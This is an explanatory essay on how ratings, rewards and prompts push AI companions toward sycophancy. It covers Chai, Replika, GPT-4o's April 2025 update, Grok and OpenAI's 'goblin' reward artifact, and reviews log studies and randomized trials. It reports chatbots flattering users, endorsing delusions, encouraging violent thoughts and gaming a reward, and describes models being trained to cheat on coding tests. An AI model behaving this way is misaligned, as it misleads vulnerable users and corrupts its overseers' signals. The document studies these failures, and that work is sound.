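The company ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. In the most informative test, it gave new users the same chatbot with one of three reward models or with none, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

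| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A gain of 30.3% means that about 130 users stayed for every 100 who would have stayed otherwise. The reward that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back, so the rewards rank differently on the two measures of engagement. The second row is also some evidence that users were getting better replies, since people who are happy with a reply have less reason to request another.

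Explicit ratings were less useful. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, the maximum. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, but one trained to predict ratings of three stars or more increased it by about 10%, apparently because avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding perfect ones.

Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. They didn't check whether the chosen replies were more flattering or less truthful, or whether users were better off after a month of longer conversations. Any of several changes could have produced the same gains, including better storytelling, more agreement and more awkward goodbyes.

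### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

Users' reactions determined which replies Chai's companion sent, but Replika's developer removed erotic roleplay, a subscription feature that many users wanted. On 3 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed the feature for users everywhere.

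*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company gave users no warning of the update. Companions that had joined in before now answered bluntly, "let's change the subject". Some users who had never paid for the feature also said that their companion's personality had changed. Users described heartbreak and rejection on Reddit, and moderators there posted links to suicide prevention services. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

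The companion's behaviour moved towards what its developer now wanted, so this wasn't value drift. The developer's values conflicted with the ones users had imposed on the companion, and some users had built a relationship around the behaviour that disappeared.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction by analysing 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points. That share fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022, so the season doesn't explain the increase. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

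The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to the change, and 40 described losing the companion altogether. People who post on a Replika forum are probably more attached than the average user, so these figures can't show how common such grief was.

An experiment with 320 users of various companion apps tested whether people would mourn less after an unwelcome update if they could restore the old version. Participants imagined that an update had made their companion cold and uninterested in them. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn at a level of 51 if the change was permanent and 39 if they could restore the old version. The lower figure was still well above the 8 reported when the imagined update changed nothing and offered no option to restore.

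In a further experiment, users reported slightly more mourning even when the imagined update only made the companion better at understanding them. This matters for developers trying to make a companion less sycophantic. If Mara's companion became more candid overnight, she might experience the improvement as coldness. Keeping her account and memories might not reassure her. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Lee et al., 2026) summarizes later research showing that preserving a user's data doesn't determine whether they think the companion is still the same one. Users describe such a loss as a deletion, a departure or a death.

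### Why GPT-4o's sycophancy passed the tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the closest real case to the theory of ratings, because it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also improved how the model used memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

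Several changes can together make training favour agreeable replies over candid ones, even if none would do so alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose candid replies initially score 0.4 points more than agreeable ones, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15 points. Candid replies still lead by 0.25 after any one change and by 0.1 after any two. After all three, agreeable replies lead by 0.05, and training starts to favour them.

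The role of memory is less certain. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. That fits the differences Jain and colleagues found between models.

Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than flattery of ordinary users.

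The A/B test also looked good, since the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, so good ratings were almost guaranteed if the training had worked at all. Those ratings didn't measure whether the replies were good for users.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI did not say how often testers had felt something was off about updates that turned out fine, which makes the decision harder to judge, even if the testers' unease looks like an obvious warning in hindsight.

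OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that the model's behaviour was wrong. After withdrawing the update, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over personality problems, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that users soon tire of, but less in cases where the chatbot changes what satisfies them. For instance, Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who becomes a believer in conspiracy theories and would report high satisfaction for years.

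### Grok: the user's worldview and the owner's

People can summon Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in public by tagging it in a post on the social network X. In July 2025 it had two separate problems. It reinforced the views of users it replied to, and it looked up its owner's views.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. xAI traced this to outdated instructions that a software update had added to the model's context, where they stayed for 16 hours. In an explanation quoted by the AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), the company said it identified the harmful instructions through ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed.

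According to xAI, three lines in Grok's instructions led it to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread. The first line described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply, and the third instructed it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

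xAI fixed the problem by deleting the instructions, and KEYT reports that it also froze Grok's account on X that evening. This explanation attributes the behavior to the instructions rather than the model's weights. A well-meaning developer could easily tell a companion to match the user's tone and be engaging. People noticed Grok's replies within hours because they were public, but a companion that reinforced one user's hatreds would do so in private.

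xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that in June, Musk had objected to Grok's statement that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, and said he was working on it. A few weeks later, xAI rewrote Grok's published instructions. A line added on 6 July told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The antisemitic posts began two days later. xAI blamed other lines, which, as Willison (2025) pointed out, were missing from the instructions it had published. Outsiders therefore couldn't repeat the ablations to see whether the deliberate rewrite had contributed.

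The second problem appeared in Grok 4, which xAI released that same week. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering "Israel". The system prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of controversial questions, but no instruction to consult Musk.

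Willison guessed that the model looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. When he asked whom "one" should support, it searched more broadly and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

xAI later gave much the same explanation. The model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. It also said that this behaviour was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports. A fix to the model would make sense if training had produced the tendency, because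 a new line in the prompt can only hold it down.

In an earlier and more direct case, according to PolitiFact, users discovered in February 2025 that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about spreaders of misinformation to keep it from naming Musk. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

Researchers could help distinguish a user's influence from an owner's by asking a chatbot the same political question from a conservative's account and a socialist's. The two answers will differ if the chatbot mirrors its users, but if it follows its owner, they will be the same and match what the owner has said. An owner's influence reaches far more people, but many of them will disagree with the answer and may ask where it came from. Users whose companion mirrors them don't have that disagreement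 to make them suspicious.

### How one personality's reward spread goblins

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI let ChatGPT users choose a personality. The reward for one of these, "Nerdy", also changed a model's behaviour outside that persona. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents the case and explains why its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

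The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked the team to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

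The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. Those replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. These shares imply that goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

Nerdy's system prompt partly explains this. It described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. But it didn't mention goblins, and the habit grew from one model to the next, which suggested that training was amplifying it.

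To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. Without matching tasks, creature words might have scored well only because they appeared more often in easy ones. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If creature words had no effect on the reward, a figure near half would have been more likely. The percentage doesn't measure how strong the preference was.

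OpenAI had meant to reward a playful style, but its scoring procedure gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins, an easy way to seem playful.

### How the habit left its persona

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading to responses without the prompt, it tracked how often the model used the creature words in each condition during training. As their use rose with the prompt, it also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion.

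This is consistent with the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. In a hypothetical example, the share of replies mentioning goblins might rise from 1% to 10% with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. Both rates would have grown tenfold, but a goblin would still be a hundred times as likely in a Nerdy reply.

The habit spread unevenly through the finished product. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy personality, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, but fell in Efficient and Professional, according to PC Gamer's reading of an OpenAI chart. A sober persona's instructions can apparently curb a habit that training has made more common.

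OpenAI thinks a feedback loop may have spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If rewarded replies contain the habit, so will the examples, and the next round of training will teach the model to imitate it even without a reward.

A small share of such replies could be enough. Suppose that 5% of the examples come from Nerdy training and that a tenth of those mention goblins, while only 0.01% of the others do. Then about 0.5% of all examples mention goblins, roughly 50 times the rate in the others. A model that imitated the whole collection regardless of the prompt would mention goblins at that higher rate with every user.

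When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search confirms that the tic had entered the data, but it doesn't show how much of the spread came from reuse and how much from the model's personas sharing the same weights.

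OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already begun. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons". The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who want the goblin references back.

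### Repeating the goblins in the laboratory

A controlled experiment has since tested when a habit stays with the persona that learned it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins, to be sycophantic, to cheat on coding tests or to reason more briefly. They taught each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 trained models, and measured how narrowly it stayed with its prompt:

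narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A habit's narrowness is how much more often it appears under the training prompt than under other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of replies under its training prompt and 20% under the others, the narrowness is 70 percentage points. The researchers also measured how far each prompt moved a model's activations from those of its default persona before training. Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower habits, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. For example, when a model learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts.

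Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that all of a model's personas share a default persona. Training under a prompt that resembles the default changes the shared part, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes something local. To test this, they first trained a playful persona to answer ordinary web text as the default would, and then taught it a new habit. Habits learned after this step spread more widely:

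| Habit taught to the playful persona | Narrowness without the first step | Narrowness after it |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Teaching a model one behaviour without a system prompt made behaviours it later learned under system prompts spread further beyond those prompts. Narrowness, the measure of how well a behaviour stays confined to its prompt, fell from 63.5 points to 4.8 when both stages taught the model to mention goblins, which was the largest drop. That result is partly trivial, because the model already mentioned goblins by default after the first stage. But narrowness also fell when the two stages taught different behaviours. A personality a company adds late in training may therefore be harder to confine to its prompt than the same personality added to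 a fresh model.

In these experiments, fine-tuning alone spread the habits between prompts, without OpenAI's loop of reusing the model's replies. Direct transfer is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for the goblin case, although training a small model to imitate examples is quite different from months of reinforcement learning in a large one.

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues also tested a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that preserves a reference persona while another is trained. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the cheating rate from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate. A company could try the same penalty when training an optional personality, to protect the default that most people use.

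### From a verbal habit to a value

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are a verbal habit and are no evidence that its values drifted. Calling a software bug a "little goblin" doesn't mean that a model favours one person over another, or comfort over truth.

It does show that rewarding one optional persona can change how a model talks to people who never chose it. If a company trains a "loyal friend" personality with a reward that favours taking the user's side, its default companion could also become more likely to side with users, including Mara, who never asked for that. In the table above, sycophancy was less confined to its training prompt than goblins were, which makes this worry more concrete. But part of that difference may come from how strongly each model learned its habit. Narrowness can't be higher than the habit's rate under the training prompt, so a weakly learned habit will always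 score low.

Values may spread less easily than the goblins did. Probably no other part of OpenAI's training discouraged the goblins before the company noticed them, whereas rewards for accuracy and for following published rules would often penalize a reply that backed a false accusation. But those rewards failed to contain sycophancy in April 2025.

Detection is the harder problem because no single word marks a reply that unfairly takes Mara's side. OpenAI took several months to find the cause of the "goblin" replies, even though anyone can search a billion replies for that word. To find the unfair replies, a company would need to know what happened to Mara's slides, or at least have a judge that reads the version history and doesn't share the model's bias.

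### What the companies' accounts can't settle

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days, so its account rests mainly on comparing replies from before and after the update. It also had no version of GPT-5.5 trained the same way but without the goblin examples. Chai had proper control groups but used them only to measure engagement. Academics studying Replika had to construct a comparison afterwards from forum posts and the previous year's data.

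In most of these cases, including the GPT-4o update, several things also changed at once. Each new model in the goblin case differed from the last in many other ways. xAI deliberately rewrote Grok's instructions and accidentally restored old ones within days of each other.

Companies choose what to disclose, too. Users had noticed the flattery, the antisemitic posts and the goblins before OpenAI and xAI explained them. Companies are much less likely to publicly explain problems that users enjoy, or that appear only in private conversations with a few vulnerable people. A company also has reason to give a cause that sounds accidental, such as outdated code, rather than a decision by its managers. xAI's account may be true, but outsiders had little way to check it without the missing instructions.

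A company could fix much of this by keeping a small, random group of users on the old model after each update. It could then compare the two models on honesty and users' lives outside the app, as well as ratings, and publish the results whether or not anyone had complained.

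## Studies of users: conversation logs and randomized trials

Chandra and colleagues showed that, in theory, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with its user can mislead even an ideal reasoner. Researchers have since looked for the same process in real people. Some have read conversation logs, while others have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and compared the results.

### Logs from people who reported harm

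The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling by early 2026, according to Chandra and colleagues. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people with such experiences. Some came through the support group, some answered a survey about chatbots and harm, and journalists referred others after investigating their stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

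Based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, one user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character a chatbot played while they were writing a screenplay together. A third died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The researchers used the logs and clinical questionnaires to develop 28 codes for what a user or chatbot might do in a message. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three previous messages as context. To check the model, human raters judged 20 messages per code, half of them chosen because the model had flagged them.

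| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, averaged across users | Flagged messages that most raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is less reliable than those for affirmation and sentience. In a small check, raters confirmed only 4 in 13 flagged messages, and they often disagreed about this code. If that rate held across the logs, the true share would be nearer 12%.

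Users endorsed delusions in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots did so in about twice that share of theirs. The chatbots didn't necessarily start the delusions, since a user can state a belief once and the chatbot can elaborate on it for several replies.

Two researchers confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. The paper gives two different figures for how often chatbots encouraged those thoughts, a third of cases in its introduction and 17% later in the text. Only two users sent five or more such messages, so neither figure is a guide to how chatbots usually respond.

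A larger problem is how the logs were selected. The participants felt harmed and were willing to share their logs, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. They also had no comparison logs from people who were fine, so they couldn't rule out that chatbots also affirm users in 65% of messages about ordinary topics, such as holiday plans. Moore was suitably cautious when he told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

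Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same stage. Romantic talk may keep people in the conversation, but people who are already attached may also talk longer and express romantic interest more often.

### Who keeps a delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to ask whether the chatbot influenced the user or only echoed them. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades. After n further turns by the speaker it influences, a message adds this much to the log-odds that the speaker endorses a delusion:

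β · exp(−λn)

β is the initial strength of the influence and λ is how quickly it fades. Effects from several messages add up, so frequent delusional messages can have a large combined effect.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves | Average combined effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
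| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect fades very quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker but becomes the stronger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages have the largest combined effect, nearly tripling the odds of another delusional reply on average. Users' own delusional messages affect them about as strongly and for about as long, so the chatbot's combined effect is probably larger because chatbots produced more delusional messages, whose effects built up.

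Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence that the user and chatbot reinforce each other, but it doesn't prove causation. A user's worsening mental state could make both sides' messages more delusional over time. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, which may have exaggerated the links between neighbouring messages. An experiment would settle whether the link is causal, but deliberately inducing delusions would be unethical.

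If chatbots sustain delusions mainly by staying consistent with what they have already said, training a companion to keep a steady persona could make the problem worse. Starting a new conversation might help, unless the app has saved the delusional belief as a memory.

### A week of conversations with Claude

A much larger study avoids the problem of recruiting only people who felt harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. Claude models classified the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

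The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Anthropic reports it in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily.

The overall rate is a poor guide to companions because around 40% of the conversations were about software. Fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In the conversations with potential to distort reality, chatbots validated what the user already believed more often than they invented false information, which was rare. Most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation. This resembles the loop in the 19 logs, but this sample was not selected for harm.

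Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and many users would never come back to report a regret. Signs of harm were more common when users were strongly attached to the AI. Most of that attachment was to the AI itself rather than to a character the user had created.

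### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

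Ratings therefore seem to penalize harm that users notice and reward some harm that they don't. Mara may give her companion a thumbs-down if she sends Tom an angry message and regrets it, but a thumbs-up if she only becomes convinced that he sabotaged her. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

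High ratings from users also don't necessarily lead to high rewards in training. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Although users appeared to prefer such replies, selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidates made them neither much more nor much less common.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. Changes in the models could explain this, but so could changes in who used Claude, who gave ratings, or how much people were willing to confide.

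### Eleven models compared with people

Logs don't show what a user would have thought after a different reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions.

| Questions | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
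|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 86% |
| Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the poster | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The first row is the source of the widely quoted claim that AI models affirm users 49% more than people do. The 2025 preprint gives 47% for this comparison, and its chart labels each model's bar with the difference from the human rate of 39%. The 47% is therefore most likely in percentage points, which would mean the models affirmed users about 86% of the time. If it were a relative increase, their rate would be about 57%.

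These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, typically 885 of the 3,027 replies for general advice. So the models usually avoided taking a clear side, but when they took one, they nearly always sided with the user.

### Being right and apologizing

Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined having posted on Reddit about a conflict for which readers blamed them, then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers then asked participants how right they thought they were, and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, making amends or changing their behaviour.

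| Effect of the sycophantic AI (7-point scale) | Imagined conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The smaller effects in the second experiment better indicate how companions might affect users, because participants had their own memories of what happened and a real relationship at stake. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Differences in personality and attitudes to AI did not explain the results. The results may have occurred because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

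The first experiment compared replies that agreed with people to replies that told them they were wrong, so the difference combines the effects of agreement and criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism rather than flattery, although the two teams measured somewhat different things.

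### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies with 3,075 participants. In the first, people said they wanted emotional support and validation much more from those close to them than from AI. In the second, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt it gave them more support and validation than a neutral one did, but no more useful information. In the third, participants who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

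The fourth study tested whether these effects last. It randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, often about doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. GPT-4o tends towards sycophancy even without being asked, so the researchers had to use a second model call to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

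| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family for advice over the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.19 points lower |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
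| Emotional well-being | No significant difference |

Both significant effects are small differences on seven-point scales. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied with their social life about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. The satisfaction question was exploratory. It also covered social interactions generally, so the result doesn't show that people's closest relationships got worse.

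The researchers suggest that people became less satisfied because the sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as understood as other people did. The gap between how understood they felt by other people and by the chatbot was 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot and 0.13 with the sycophantic one. This difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social networks, so they don't seem to depend on already being isolated.

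In the fifth study, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels and chose which they would like to keep talking to. The sycophantic style was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

None of these studies followed people's political or religious views over weeks, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme.

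### Memory and relationship-seeking

The chatbots in the three-week trial kept no memory of earlier conversations, unlike most AI companions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested memory in *Tailored to you*. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that had access to earlier sessions, one that had a profile from a survey, or one that had neither.

People felt closer to the chatbot each day, but giving it memory or information about them did not increase this effect. Neither kind of personalization made people accept more impossible suggestions or report disclosing more. In an exploratory analysis, however, the number of disclosures counted in their messages rose faster when the chatbot had memory.

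Both personalized groups were less willing to follow advice after the first session. At that point the memory group's chatbot had no stored memories to use, so the likely cause is its instructions about how to personalize replies. Jain and colleagues suspected that a similar instruction made their models more sycophantic.

After five days, people in the memory and unpersonalized groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with memory feels more like a person and so competes with human advisers. But this doesn't explain the same fall in the unpersonalized group, whose chatbot had no memory. Because all three groups used a chatbot, the trial can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions repeatedly.

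The researchers may have removed some of the risk before the trial began. During a pilot, the chatbot sometimes intensified the emotional content of conversations, so they instructed it not to.

A separate trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Akbulut and colleagues report that relationship-seeking affected some measures of attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations did not change how appealing people found it or their social and emotional health, but it made them see the AI more as a friend than a tool and attribute consciousness to AI more readily. Memory may therefore change how people think of a companion before it affects their feelings or their lives.

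### Evidence of benefit

Participants in the three-week trial felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral or challenging one. But Sharma and colleagues note that neither Kirk and colleagues' trial nor a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found lasting benefits for well-being. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, many people who talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships reported following its advice, so advice can influence people's choices without lasting benefit to their well-being.

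The clearest benefit comes from a chatbot designed for therapy. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of Therabot in US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more among people who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. This comparison tests whether Therabot is better than nothing, but not whether it is better than a human therapist or even a friendly phone call.

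The evidence on loneliness points weakly the other way, since Zhao and colleagues' participants became slightly less lonely without AI assistants. But a companion designed for people with few other contacts could affect loneliness differently from a general assistant.

### The loop as a whole

These studies cover different parts of the feedback loop between users and models. The logs follow extreme cases, sometimes for thousands of messages, but don't isolate causes. The trials do, but only for mild effects over days or weeks. Anthropic's data connect conversations to ratings but don't follow the same person across conversations.

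None of these studies tracks both how a user's ratings change a companion's persona and how the changed persona then influences that user. The memory group in Akbulut and colleagues' trial comes closest, because what people said one day could shape the chatbot's replies the next. But that trial lasted only five days, and no ratings or retraining changed the model.

This gap matters because small effects can add up when they feed back. As an invented example, suppose one conversation makes Mara one point more certain about Tom. Her certainty makes the companion more agreeable, which adds a further g points after the next conversation, then g² after the one after that, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is

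1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

Mara ends up 1.4 points more certain if g is 0.3 and 10 points more certain if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, her certainty keeps rising until something outside the conversation stops it.

A trial in which the chatbot starts afresh each time, with a fixed level of sycophancy, removes this feedback, so its results provide little evidence about g. g could also differ between people, so that most users settle after a small change while a few spiral. In that case, the mild averages in the trials and the extreme cases in the logs would both be accurate.

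## What a user should be allowed to change

If a companion's agreement can make a user more certain, someone has to decide how much agreement users may ask for. When Mara asks for a "completely loyal" companion, she might want a warm tone, a role such as best friend, a companion that shares her opinions, or one that backs her account of events regardless of the evidence. Hardly anyone objects to her choosing the tone. People disagree about how much control she should have over the companion's opinions and factual claims, and about what years of loyalty might do to her.

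### What the developers' rules allow

OpenAI's published rules, called the Model Spec, rank instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developers who build products on the model, then the user's. Guidelines rank below these and are defaults that a user can override. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as user and developer control within clear boundaries. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI moved its fixed rules inside the chain, so whoever controls the top level can change everything below it.

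Under these rules, Mara can set her companion's tone and role, and she can ask for the best case for almost any opinion. But choosing a trait shouldn't change the answer to a factual question, because OpenAI asks the model not to alter its stance solely to agree with a user. A loyal companion could sympathize with her about the meeting and still say that the version history points to her own save. A section OpenAI added in October 2025 also discourages replies that foster isolation or emotional reliance, so the companion shouldn't offer to replace her friends.

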